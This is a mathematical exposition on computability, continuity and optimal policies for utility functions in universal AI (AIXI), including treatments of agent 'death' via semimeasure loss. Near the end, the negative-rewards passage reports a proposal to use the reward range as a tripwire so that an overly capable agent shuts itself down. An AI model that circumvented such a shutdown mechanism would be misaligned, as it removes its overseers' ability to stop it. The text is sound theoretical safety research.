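Two infinite histories are close if they share a long beginning. If they agree for exactly $n$ steps, their distance is $2^{-n}$. Histories that first differ at step 11 are about 0.001 apart, whatever happens afterwards. Mathematicians call the set of infinite sequences with this notion of closeness a Cantor space.

A utility function $u$ is continuous if close histories have close utilities. More exactly, for every infinite history $\omega$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be an $n$ such that

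$$|u(\omega) - u(\omega')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \omega' \text{ that agrees with } \omega \text{ for } n \text{ steps.}$$

A discounted sum of rewards is continuous, because the rewards after step $n$ can change it by at most $\Gamma_{n+1}$, which tends to zero. The goal of taking action $\alpha$ at least once, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure, is discontinuous. If the agent takes $\beta$ forever, the utility is 0. But after any finite number of $\beta$s the agent could still take $\alpha$, so some histories arbitrarily close to this one have utility 1.

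### A machine answers after finitely many steps

A utility function $u$ is computable if some machine can approximate it to any precision. The machine receives the infinite history $\omega$ on a tape and a number $k$. It must eventually stop and print a number within $2^{-k}$ of $u(\omega)$.

Suppose a program that computes $u$ to within $2^{-k}$ stops on $\omega$ after reading $n$ steps of the history, and prints $q$. On any other history with the same first $n$ steps, it runs the same computation and prints $q$ again. The utilities of the two histories are both within $2^{-k}$ of $q$, so they differ by at most $2^{1-k}$. We can make $k$ as large as we like, so $u$ is continuous.

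The same theorem holds for functions of real numbers, which a machine receives as a sequence of better and better approximations. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) gives the same reason, that the machine can read only a finite part of its input before producing an output.

The proof still holds if the machine has a halting oracle. However many times the machine consults the oracle, it stops after finitely many steps and so reads only a finite part of the history. The same is true with any stronger oracle, so no oracle in the arithmetical hierarchy lets a machine compute a discontinuous utility.

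Conversely, every continuous utility is computable with some oracle. For each finite history $x$ and each $k$, we record a rational number within $2^{-k}$ of the utility of every infinite history that begins with $x$, or record that there is none. We can number the pairs $(x,k)$, so we can write this table as a single infinite list and use it as the oracle. To compute the utility of an infinite history $\omega$ to within $2^{-k}$, a machine reads more and more of $\omega$ until the table supplies a number, which must happen because the utility is continuous.

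*A topological view on algebraic computation models* (2016) states both directions for functions on infinite binary sequences. *Turing machines on represented sets, a model of computation for Analysis* (2011) describes the table more abstractly, as a rule on finite words whose output can only grow as the input grows. A function from infinite sequences to infinite sequences is continuous if any such rule produces it, and computable if a computable one does.

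*Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* points out that every function on finite strings is computable with a suitable oracle, since the oracle can list all the answers. No such list exists for a discontinuous function on infinite sequences, because no finite part of the input determines the answer.

For finite inputs, a function is limit computable exactly if a machine with a halting oracle can approximate it to any precision. This equivalence fails for infinite histories. For example, suppose the goal is to use $\alpha$ at least once. A program can guess 0 until it sees an $\alpha$ and 1 from then on, and its guesses converge to the right utility on every infinite history. But no oracle machine can compute this utility. The earlier proof used the halting oracle to find out whether the estimates would ever change again. Here, the estimates depend on an infinite history, and the oracle can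 only decide whether programs with finite inputs halt.

### Approximation from one side

A weaker requirement is that the utility be lower semicomputable. Wyeth and Hutter note that the machine can still read only a finite part of the history before it prints any given lower bound.

Suppose $u(\omega) > q$. At some point the machine outputs a lower bound above $q$, having read only finitely many steps of $\omega$, say the first $n$. Every history with the same first $n$ steps gets the same lower bound, so its utility is also above $q$. This makes $u$ lower semicontinuous, which means that histories close enough to $\omega$ cannot be much worse than $\omega$, though they may be much better.

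The goal of taking $\alpha$ at least once is lower semicomputable. The history without any $\alpha$ has utility 0, and histories close to it can have utility 1. Such upward jumps are the only ones this utility has, and lower semicontinuity allows them. The utility for never taking $\alpha$ can instead be approximated from above by a machine, and it is upper semicontinuous, which means that nearby histories cannot be much better. A utility that is both lower and upper semicontinuous is continuous.

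### One horizon for all histories

So far, the number of steps we need to read may depend on the history. If there are only finitely many actions and percepts, a single number is enough for all histories, because the space of infinite histories is then compact. This means that every infinite sequence of histories has a subsequence that converges to some infinite history. To find one, we pick a first step that infinitely many histories in the sequence share, which must exist because there are only finitely many possible first steps. We keep only those histories, then do the same for the second step, the third, and so on.

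Suppose that for some precision there were no common limit. Then for every $n$ there would be a history $\omega_n$ on which the machine reads more than $n$ steps. A subsequence of these histories converges to a history $\omega$, on which the machine stops after reading some number $m$ of steps. All but finitely many histories in the subsequence have the same first $m$ steps as $\omega$, so the machine stops after reading $m$ steps on them too. But for $n \ge m$ it reads more than $m$ steps on $\omega_n$, which is a contradiction.

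For each $\varepsilon$ there is therefore a horizon $H$ such that any two histories that agree for $H$ steps have utilities within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Every continuous utility function has this property, called uniform continuity, because we can repeat the argument for a machine with an oracle. The utility function must also be bounded, because at precision 1 the machine prints only finitely many numbers, one for each history of length $H$, and every history's utility is within 1 of one of them.

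If the utility is computable, a program can also find the horizon. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a simple search. For $H = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ in turn, the program runs the machine on every history of length $H$. If the machine tries to read past the end of any of them, the program moves on to the next $H$. Otherwise it has found a horizon. The search always ends because of compactness, but it can take long: with two actions and four percepts, there are $8^H$ histories to try. (The machine should work at precision $\varepsilon/2$. Yang and colleagues ask for precision $\varepsilon$, which guarantees only that the two utilities are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other.)

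If there are infinitely many possible percepts, there may be no common horizon. Suppose the first percept can be any positive whole number $n$, and the utility is 1 if the agent takes $\alpha$ at step $n+1$ and 0 otherwise. A machine can compute this utility by reading $n$ and then checking the action at step $n+1$. But $n$ can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed number of steps is always enough to determine the utility.

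### How this differs from the effective horizon

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted reward sums of two histories that agree for $H$ steps differ by at most $\Gamma_{H+1}$. They differ by exactly this much when every later reward is 1 in one history and 0 in the other. The horizon for precision $\varepsilon$ is therefore the first $H$ with $\Gamma_{H+1} \le \varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one percent of the total weight, the horizon is 459 steps, the same as the effective horizon at step 1.

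We count a utility function's horizon from the start of the history, but the effective horizon from the agent's current step. With $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$, the first 61 steps hold 99% of the total weight, yet the effective horizon at step 62 is about 6,100 steps. This is because we divide the value in the earlier sections by $\Gamma_t$, which magnifies whatever is left. A general utility function has no such factor, so if we measure losses in units of utility, every policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after $H$ steps.

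A continuous utility can also have horizons that no program can find. One example uses the earlier discount function, which is computable but has uncomputable tail sums. Its discounted sum of rewards is continuous and lower semicomputable. If a program could find the horizon for each $\varepsilon$, it could add up the weights within the horizon to compute the total weight $\Gamma_1$, which is impossible. The utility is not computable either, since a history with a reward of 1 at every step has utility $\Gamma_1$. Continuity is therefore not sufficient for computability, although it is necessary.

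### Horizons make goals learnable

Yang and colleagues use horizons to show that an agent can learn to pursue a goal. In their setting, the environment has finitely many states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, with unknown probabilities. The agent can return to the initial state at any time. A goal is learnable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a number of samples after which an algorithm outputs an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$. This number may depend only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, not on the unknown probabilities.

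They prove that every continuous goal is learnable if we count only samples, and that every computable goal is learnable by an algorithm with bounded running time. To prove this, they cut the goal off at its horizon $H$, score each history of length $H$ by the utility of one fixed continuation, and treat each history up to that length as a separate state. This gives an ordinary problem with a reward at step $H$, for which a learning algorithm already exists.

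Yang and colleagues calculate that if the cutoff and the learning algorithm each have an error of at most $\varepsilon'$, the final policy is $2\varepsilon'$-optimal. The correct bound is $3\varepsilon'$, because the cutoff can make the chosen policy's estimated value too high and the best policy's too low. Setting $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/3$ instead of $\varepsilon/2$ makes the final policy $\varepsilon$-optimal. The number of samples is finite but can be enormous. With ten state-action pairs and a horizon of 459 steps, there are about $10^{459}$ histories to treat as states.

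Without a horizon, rare events can make learning impossible. Suppose one of two actions reaches a target state with probability $p$ at each step, the other never does, and the goal is to reach the target eventually. If the agent repeats the right action forever, it is certain to succeed. But for any number of samples fixed in advance, $p$ may be so small that the samples almost certainly show no difference between the two actions. With a horizon of $H$ steps, the right action reaches the target with probability at most $Hp$, so the agent loses little by choosing the wrong one when $p$ is small.

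In 2022, Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that the only learnable formulas in linear temporal logic are those whose truth depends on a bounded number of steps. This logic expresses goals such as "eventually reach the target" or "always avoid the lava". A variant called geometric linear temporal logic lets each "eventually" or "always" expire with a fixed probability at every step, which makes all its goals continuous. If a goal has one such operator and it expires with probability 0.1 per step, two histories that agree for 44 steps have utilities within 0.01 of each other.

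Continuity is not necessary for learning, though. Yang and colleagues give the example of a goal that assigns utility 0 to the sequence *abaabaaab...*, in which the runs of *a* keep getting longer, and utility 1 to every other sequence. An agent has nothing to learn here, because every policy that looks only at the current state has utility 1 with certainty. Yang and colleagues instead argue that all policies are equally good because no chain with finitely many states can produce the sequence. But they also allow policies with memory, which could produce it if *a* and *b* stand for actions.

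None of this guarantees that AIXI will learn. It cannot return to an initial state, and its environments may have infinitely many states and contain traps.

### Why an agent might have no optimal policy

Continuity also guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Two policies are close if they choose the same actions after all histories up to some large length. There are finitely many such histories, so the space of policies is compact for the same reason as the space of histories. If two policies agree for $H$ steps, where $H$ is the utility's horizon for $\varepsilon$, each history of $H$ steps has the same probability under both, so their expected utilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the supremum. By compactness, a subsequence converges to some policy, and this policy attains the supremum because expected utility is continuous.

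*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves this for discounted rewards. The proof allows discount weights with an infinite sum, as long as the expected discounted reward after step $t$ tends to zero uniformly over all policies. Wyeth and Hutter apply the same argument to every continuous utility.

They also give an example of what can go wrong. The agent receives a single, undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the first step at which it takes action $\alpha$. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, acting at step 100 earns 0.99, and never acting earns nothing. Whenever the agent plans to act, it would earn more by waiting one more step, so policies can get arbitrarily close to a value of 1 but never reach it. Policies that act later and later converge to the policy that never acts. Their utility approaches 1, but the utility of the policy they converge to is 0.

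Geometric discounting removes the problem. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent maximises $0.99^t(1 - 1/t)$, which reaches its maximum of about 0.814 at both $t = 10$ and $t = 11$.

The example also exposes an error in an earlier version of the existence theorem. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) required only that, for each policy separately, the expected reward after step $t$ tends to zero. The waiting example meets this condition, because each policy either acts at some fixed step and earns nothing afterwards, or never acts and earns nothing at all. Yet the example has no optimal policy. The later version of the theorem requires the limit to be uniform over policies, which rules out the example because at every step $t$ some policy still has almost the full reward ahead of it.

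### Only upward jumps are dangerous

The utility in the waiting example is lower semicomputable, because a program can print 0 until it sees the first $\alpha$ and then print $1 - 1/t$. So neither lower semicomputability nor lower semicontinuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

Upper semicontinuity does. Let $u$ be bounded and upper semicontinuous, and suppose for now that the environment never ends. Let $V_*(h)$ be the highest expected utility of the whole history once $h$ has happened, and let $\pi$ always take an action for which this is highest. Let $u_t(\omega)$ be the highest utility among all histories that agree with $\omega$ for $t$ steps (or the least upper bound, if there is no highest). If $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps and $V_*$ is the optimal value at the start, then

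$$V_* = \mathbb{E}_\pi[V_*(h_t)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[u_t] \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[u] \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The first equality holds because a best action never lowers the expected value of what is still possible. The inequality holds because no policy can do better than the best continuation. As $t$ grows, $u_t(\omega)$ falls to $u(\omega)$ by the definition of upper semicontinuity. The expected utility of $\pi$ is therefore at least $V_*$, so $\pi$ is optimal.

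In the waiting example, the last step of this proof fails. As long as the agent waits, a utility close to 1 remains possible, so $u_t$ stays at 1, but the utility of waiting forever is 0. An agent that always takes an action with the highest $V_*(ha)$ waits forever and loses everything, even though no single step of waiting lowers the utility it can still achieve. Discounting prevented this in the earlier calculation, where the losses from single actions added up to the total loss.

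The jump is a problem only because of its direction. If waiting forever had utility 2 instead of 0, the utility would still be discontinuous, but waiting forever would be optimal.

### The iterative value is discontinuous

To apply this test to the iterative value, which counts only endless histories, we must also include histories that end. As before, we can let an ended history continue forever with a percept that means "it is over". A history that ends after 1,000 steps is then close to every endless history that shares its first 1,000 steps, and the space remains compact.

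(Wyeth and Hutter define continuity for finite and infinite histories together by a limit formula that agrees with this. They add that it comes from a topology generated by the sets of all continuations of a finite history. That cannot be right, because the only such set that contains the empty history is the whole space, so only constant functions would be continuous.)

With discount weights $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$ and a reward of 1 at every step, an endless history has utility 1 under both definitions. If the history instead ends after 1,000 steps, its recursive utility is $1 - 2^{-1000}$, but its iterative utility is 0. The recursive utility is continuous, with the same horizons as before, while the iterative utility is discontinuous at every endless history with a positive discounted sum of rewards.

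This utility function is upper semicontinuous because all its jumps are downward, from an endless history to nearby ones that end. If we judge every policy by this utility over the whole history, an optimal policy exists. The earlier example with a safe action and a gamble had no optimal policy only because the iterative value drops rewards already received, which in effect changes the agent's utility function over time. If we keep the first reward in the total, the safe action is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.1 at both steps, so the two steps no longer conflict.

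The discontinuity also explains why the iterative value is at a higher level than the recursive one. Suppose a utility is computable on finite and infinite histories together. To approximate its optimal value to within $\varepsilon$, we compute the horizon $H$ and consider only histories up to that length. We need the probability of each one, including the probability that it ends early (the semimeasure loss). A machine with a halting oracle can approximate these probabilities, and the remaining calculation takes finitely many sums and maxima. So for every computable utility and every lower semicomputable environment, the optimal value is limit computable wherever the history so far has positive probability.

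The iterative utility has no such horizon, since an ending can cancel all the rewards at any time. But we can approach its value from above, as the earlier proof that it is in $\Pi_2$ did with $g(m)$. Before division, $g(m)$ is the highest expected value of $u_m$ for the iterative utility, because the future rewards it includes are those of the best continuation.

A strong enough oracle lets a machine compute the iterative value, even though no oracle lets it compute the iterative utility of an infinite history. The value can be computed because it is a function of the finite history so far, with the expectation taken over all the ways that history can continue. A discontinuous utility can therefore still have a value in the arithmetical hierarchy, in this case one level higher than any computable utility could require.

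## What must rewards satisfy for their value to be approximated from below?

For every computable utility, a machine can produce estimates that converge to the optimal value. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and we don't divide by the probability of the history so far, every estimate is also a lower bound. Continuity is not enough to guarantee this, because the utility of a history must also never fall as the history continues. For discounted rewards, this means that no reward may be negative.

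Unless stated otherwise, the value of a policy in this section is its expected discounted reward from the start, not divided by $\Gamma_1$. At the start the history is empty and has probability 1, so conditioning on it has no effect.

### What each assumption does

Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that the discount function is summable and lower semicomputable.

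| Assumption | Where the proofs use it |
|---|---|
| Rewards are at least 0 | Looking further ahead never lowers the reward a policy has collected |
| Rewards are at most 1 | For AIMU, everything beyond the effective horizon is negligible |
| The discount is summable | Values are finite, and an optimal policy exists |
| The discount is lower semicomputable | A program can approximate the collected reward and $\Gamma_t$ from below |
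| There are finitely many actions | A machine can compare all actions, and a policy in $\Sigma_n$ or $\Pi_n$ is in $\Delta_n$ |
| There are finitely many percepts | The expectation over the next percept is a finite sum |

The value can still be approximated from below when there are infinitely many percepts or actions. With infinitely many percepts, a program can add the terms of the expectation one by one, and the total never falls because no term is negative. With infinitely many actions, the program can keep track of the highest lower bound found so far for any action. The supremum over actions is still lower semicomputable, but there may be no best action, for example if action $n$ earns $1 - 1/n$.

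The assumption about the discount is harder to give up. In an environment that gives a reward $r$ at step 1 and nothing afterwards, every policy has value $\gamma_1 r$. If $r = 1$ and programs can approximate $\gamma_1$ only from above, they can approximate the value only from above too. The same problem arises if programs can approximate $r$ only from above.

If the set of percepts is finite, there are only finitely many rewards, so they are bounded. Requiring them to lie between 0 and 1 then only fixes their scale and sign, and the choice of scale is harmless. With infinitely many percepts, rewards could be unbounded, and *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) shows that, under some further assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is then undefined. For example, suppose environment $n$ gives a reward of $2^n$ at the first step. Specifying $n$ takes at most about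 $2\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant, so the weight of this environment in the universal mixture is at least some positive constant times $1/n^2$. The rewards grow much faster than the weights shrink, so the expected reward is infinite. If other environments give a reward of $-2^n$, the expectation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

### The environment does the hard part

Each percept contains a reward, which the agent can read off using a finite table. The discounted reward of a history is therefore easy to calculate, even if a reward depends on something that no program can decide. The difficulty is in predicting which reward will arrive, which is part of predicting the environment.

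Suppose we want an environment whose reward at step 1 is 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 if it doesn't. The environment can run program $n$ and output a reward of 1 once it halts. However long this takes, the reward still arrives at step 1, because time steps count percepts rather than computing time. But if the program never halts, the environment keeps running it and never outputs the 0. This is why the environment in Leike and Hutter's hardness proof stops producing percepts when the program doesn't halt.

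Even an environment that guesses cannot give reward 0 with probability above 1/2 exactly when program $n$ never halts. Its probabilities are lower semicomputable, so if the program never halts, we would eventually find a lower bound above 1/2 that confirms it. By running the program at the same time, we could then decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

The environment could instead run the program one step per time step, as in the earlier example of a hidden tie, and give reward 0 until the program halts. But because of the discount, the reward for a late halt would then add almost nothing to the value. To give the full reward for a late halt, the environment has to run the program between two percepts, and it may then never produce the second one.

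Some probability is missing where the environment should have given a reward of 0. The recursive value is unaffected, because a history that ends adds no further reward. But if the reward for "no" were supposed to be $-1$, the agent would receive 0 instead.

### Death or ignorance

With a utility function on whole histories, we have to decide what an ended history is worth. Wyeth and Hutter first show that a semimeasure determines a unique ordinary probability measure $P$ on finite and infinite histories together. Let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that the policy and the environment produce a history that begins with $x$. The probability that the history is exactly $x$ and then ends is the semimeasure loss,

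$$P(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{z} \nu(xz),$$

where $z$ runs over all combinations of an action and a percept. Once every finite history has a utility, we can take an ordinary expectation under $P$.

The end of a history is usually read literally, as the agent's death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue for this reading in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A policy needs the latest percept to choose an action, so an agent that receives no percept never acts again. On this reading, we can assign any utility to a history that ends, just as a person may care about how their life ends.

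Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and there are reasons to expect mismatches in both directions. A robot whose cameras are destroyed might receive blank images forever, and a program that predicts this keeps printing percepts. Conversely, a program may get stuck in a loop when nothing threatens the robot.

Experience also shrinks the missing probability. Suppose one environment has a 10% chance of ending at every step, and its rescaled version never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the first environment relative to the second by 0.9, so after 50 steps the relative weight is about a two-hundredth of what it was. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true chance is, though its estimate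 for actions it does not take may stay high.

Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting the missing probability as ignorance instead. A program that prints nothing more has stopped making predictions, so we learn nothing from it about what happens next. The semimeasure then gives only a lower bound on the probability of each event. Many ordinary probability measures satisfy all these bounds, and the set of these measures is called the core. We obtain each of them by distributing the missing probability at $x$ in some way among the infinite histories that begin with $x$. Theories of imprecise probability use sets like this to describe an agent that cannot settle on a single measure.

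### The Choquet integral

An agent with a set of measures still needs a rule for choosing. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after Gustave Choquet, who introduced it in 1954. For a utility $u \ge 0$ on infinite histories it is

$$\oint u \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db .$$

For an ordinary probability measure, this is a standard formula for the expectation. For a semimeasure, $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that is certain to go to histories with a utility of at least $b$. It includes the probability of infinite histories with such a utility, and it includes the missing probability at a finite history $x$ only if *every* infinite continuation of $x$ has a utility of at least $b$.

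So the missing probability at $x$ counts towards $\nu(u \ge b)$ exactly if the worst continuation of $x$ reaches $b$. If we write $\underline{u}(x)$ for the utility of the worst continuation (or the greatest lower bound, if there is no worst one), and let $\underline{u}$ agree with $u$ on infinite histories, then $\nu(u \ge b) = P(\underline{u} \ge b)$. Integrating over $b$ gives

$$\oint u \, d\nu = \mathbb{E}_P[\underline{u}].$$

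The Choquet integral is thus an ordinary expected utility in which every ended history has the utility of its worst continuation. For bounded utilities, it is also the lowest expected utility under any measure in the core. An agent that maximises it looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

Wyeth and Hutter give a simple example, a semimeasure that produces no bits with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces an endless sequence of fair coin flips. Let the utility be the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are these flips. The flips are worth 0.5 on average, and the worst possible sequence is worth 0, so the Choquet integral is 0.25. On the death reading, the value would be 0.25 plus half of whatever utility we choose for the empty sequence.

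Their Theorem 11 connects this with AIXI's usual goal. It shows that if there are finitely many possible rewards, including 0 and no negative ones, then the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the recursive value. The worst continuation of any history gives reward 0 forever, so a history that ends is worth only the rewards already collected. An agent that assumes the worst continuation therefore behaves the same as one that assumes it will die.

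### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a "perilous" environment in which 0 is not a possible reward. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, and a risky action, which gives a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, the environment ends with probability 1/2 before giving the reward. The discount weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$.

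Always playing safe has a recursive value of 1. An agent that always takes the risk receives its $t$-th reward with probability $2^{-t}$, so its recursive value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2 = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Both actions earn 1 on average at the next step. The risky one is worse only because it may make the agent lose all later rewards.

Now take the Choquet integral. The risky agent's history ends after exactly $t$ rewards with probability $2^{-t-1}$. It has then collected $2(1-2^{-t})$, and the worst continuation pays 1 at every later step, which adds $2^{-t}$. The utility of the ended history is therefore $2 - 2^{-t}$, and the value is

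$$\sum_{t=0}^\infty 2^{-t-1}\,(2 - 2^{-t}) = 2 - \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

Like the safe agent, the risky agent can count on a reward of at least 1 at every step, but it sometimes gets a second 1. These extra rewards add $\sum_t 4^{-t} = 1/3$ to the risky policy's value. The safe policy still has a value of 1 because its history never ends, so the preference reverses. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet integral of the risky policy exceeds its recursive value here, but they do not compute the integral.

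For comparison, we can add the iterative value and Solomonoff's rescaling, under which the risky action always pays 2.

| How we treat the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Only endless histories count (iterative value) | 1 | 0 |
| Ended histories earn nothing more (recursive value) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
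| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

Two rows of this table differ only in whether 0 is listed as a possible reward. The environment never gives a reward of 0 in either case, but listing it lowers the value of the worst continuation and makes the agent act cautiously. The agent's designer therefore has to be careful about which rewards they declare possible, including any they never intend to use.

The worst continuation also need not be consistent with anything the agent has learned about the environment. In the perilous environment, the reward always equals the number of the action (1 for safe and 2 for risky), but the worst continuation can break this rule. It can also include actions that the agent would never take. Suppose the utility is 1 minus the total discount weight of the steps at which the agent takes action $\beta$, and the environment ends immediately. A policy that never takes $\beta$ still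 has a Choquet value of 0, because in the worst continuation the agent takes $\beta$ forever.

### When the value is lower semicomputable

To see which utilities allow approximation from below, we can write the expected utility as a sum of changes. Let $u$ be a computable and continuous utility on finite and infinite histories together, let $u(\varnothing)$ be the utility of the empty history, and let $x^-$ be the history $x$ without its last step. Then

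$$\mathbb{E}_P[u] = u(\varnothing) + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\; \sum_{|x| = t} \nu(x)\,\big[u(x) - u(x^-)\big].$$

Each step can raise or lower the utility the history would have if it ended there. The formula weights each change by the probability that the history reaches that step. For a discounted sum of rewards, the change at step $t$ is $\gamma_t r_t$, so the formula reduces to the recursive value.

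If the utility of a history never falls as the history continues, no bracket is negative. If the policy is also computable and the environment is lower semicomputable, a program can approximate each $\nu(x)$ from below, and therefore the whole sum.

This condition is also necessary. Suppose the utility falls from $u(x)$ to $u(xz)$ when one more step $z$ follows the history $x$. Consider an environment that produces the percepts in $x$, picks a number $n$ with probability $2^{-n-1}$ without showing it to the agent, and runs program $n$. If the program halts, the environment produces the percept in $z$ and then ends. Otherwise it produces nothing after $x$. Let $c$ be the probability that the chosen program halts. A policy that takes the actions in $x$ and $z$ has the value

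$$u(x) - c\,\big[u(x) - u(xz)\big].$$

Lower bounds that rise to this value would give us upper bounds that fall to $c$. We can approximate $c$ from below by running all programs, so $c$ would be computable, and we could use it to solve the halting problem. Therefore, for a computable and continuous utility, the value of every computable policy is lower semicomputable in every lower semicomputable environment if and only if the utility never falls along a history.

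The utility of the worst continuation always meets this condition, because each new step rules out some continuations and the worst one left cannot be worse than the previous worst. This is the main reason Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 16 holds. The theorem applies to any utility $u \ge 0$ that is continuous and lower semicomputable on infinite histories. The Choquet value of such a $u$ is lower semicomputable for every policy and environment whose joint probabilities $\nu(x)$ are lower semicomputable, and the optimal Choquet value is lower semicomputable in every lower semicomputable environment.

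A program first has to approximate $\underline{u}(x)$ from below, even though $x$ has infinitely many continuations. To confirm that $\underline{u}(x) > q$, it runs the approximation of $u$ for longer and longer on all continuations of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. It stops when it has a lower bound above $q$ for every continuation of some length. If it never stopped, there would be unconfirmed continuations of every length. By compactness (König's lemma), there would be an infinite history whose beginnings all stay unconfirmed. But this history has a utility above $q$, so the program must confirm it after reading a finite part.

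The brackets in the formula are differences, and a difference of two lower semicomputable numbers need not be lower semicomputable. We can avoid this problem by approximating the utility first. Let $u_k$ be the best lower bound that the machine prints for $u$ within $k$ steps, or 0 if it prints none. The machine can read at most $k$ steps of the history in that time, so $u_k$ takes finitely many rational values, and a program can compute its worst continuations exactly. The formula then gives rising lower bounds for the Choquet value of $u_k$, and that value rises to the Choquet value of $u$ as $k$ grows.

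To approximate the optimal value from below, Wyeth and Hutter sketch a proof that computes the values of all deterministic policies in parallel and keeps the highest. No program can list all these policies, because there are uncountably many. But $u_k$ depends only on the actions in the first $k$ steps, so there are finitely many cases to compare for each $k$.

They call the Choquet form essential to this proof because a value without it may not be lower semicomputable. But the result doesn't require that form. In the perilous environment, a program can approximate the recursive value from below even though it differs from the Choquet integral, because all the rewards are positive.

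### Negative rewards

If we add a constant $d$ to every reward, we would expect an agent to behave as before. This is true if the environment never ends. In general, the recursive value of a policy changes by

$$d \sum_{t=1}^\infty \gamma_t \cdot \Pr(\text{the agent receives its } t\text{-th percept}),$$

which depends on how long the policy lets the agent survive. Leike and Hutter accordingly say that rescaling the rewards is harmless if the environment is a proper measure.

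Suppose one action leads to a reward of 0.8 at every step and another ends the environment at once. With weights that sum to 1, their recursive values are 0.8 and 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the values become $-0.2$ and 0, and the agent prefers to end the environment. Martin and colleagues prove that, when rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment takes an action that leads to certain death whenever it has one. When rewards are nonnegative, the agent avoids such actions, provided that some other action has a positive value. They suggest that the reward range could serve as a tripwire, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became intelligent enough to be dangerous.

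In the perilous environment, subtracting a constant from the rewards can change which policy has the higher recursive value, even when no reward becomes negative. If we subtract 1/2, both policies have a recursive value of 1/2. If we subtract 1, so that the rewards are 0 and 1, the risky policy has a recursive value of 1/3 and the other policy has 0. Under the Choquet integral, adding a constant to the utility adds the same constant to every policy's value, so the risky policy's value is higher by 1/3 in all these cases.

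Whether we can approximate the recursive value from above or below also depends on the sign of the rewards. If all rewards are zero or negative, the utility never rises along a history, and a program can approximate the value of a computable policy from above. Approximation from below fails, for example, in an environment that gives the agent a reward of −1 when a program halts. If rewards can have both signs, neither approximation works in general. The Choquet value can still be approximated from below, because we can shift all the rewards up until none is negative, approximate the value, and then undo the shift. The drawback is that an ended history then counts as if it went on to receive the lowest possible reward forever.

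The value may not be approximable from below, but it is still limit computable, by the same horizon argument as for computable utilities. If the rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the rewards after step $m$ together change the total by at most $B\,\Gamma_{m+1}$. A machine with a halting oracle can find an $m$ at which this bound is small enough and ignore everything later. With $B = 10$ and weights $2^{-t}$, twenty steps are enough for an error below 0.00001. The optimal recursive value is therefore in $\Delta_2$ for all bounded rewards, and the policies' levels in the arithmetical hierarchy don't change either. Leike and Hutter write that their results about values require nonnegative rewards, but this result holds without that assumption, which only their proof needs.

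The same bound improves a result of Leike and Hutter on entropy-seeking agents, which receive no external reward and instead seek percepts they cannot predict. Leike and Hutter show that the optimal value for such an agent is limit computable when the horizon is fixed and finite. With discounting over an infinite future, they place it only in $\Delta_3$, because the value may not rise as the agent looks further ahead. But if discounting means weighting the surprise at step $t$ by $\gamma_t$, the optimal value is in $\Delta_2$, because the expected surprise at each step is at most the logarithm of the number of percepts, which makes the total contribution after a late enough step negligible.

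### What approximation from below is good for

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their theorem does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's ε-optimal version of AIXI, which needs only limit computability. Lower bounds on the values of two actions do not determine which action is better, since either bound may still rise. But the theorem helps with AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded computing time and program length. AIXItl relies on claims about a policy's value only if it can prove that they are not too high. If the value is lower semicomputable, there are such claims arbitrarily close to the true value, which can be used to show that AIXItl converges to AIXI, depending on the strength of its proof system.

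A lower semicomputable value usually loses that property when conditioned on a history, because the conditional value is a ratio. Wyeth and Hutter give two answers to this problem. First, a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal later, except after histories that have probability 0 under that policy. Second, after any history, the agent can maximise the value without dividing by the history's probability, since that probability is the same for every action it might take next.

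Without the division, however, a fixed margin of error is meaningless. After a history with a probability of $2^{-1000}$, the undivided values of any two actions differ by at most $2^{-1000}$ times the range of the utility, so an agent that ignores differences below 0.01 could choose anything. To stay within 0.01 of the best conditional value, it would have to know how improbable its history is. A lower bound on this probability is enough to set a safe margin, but the agent still lacks an upper bound on the values of the other actions.

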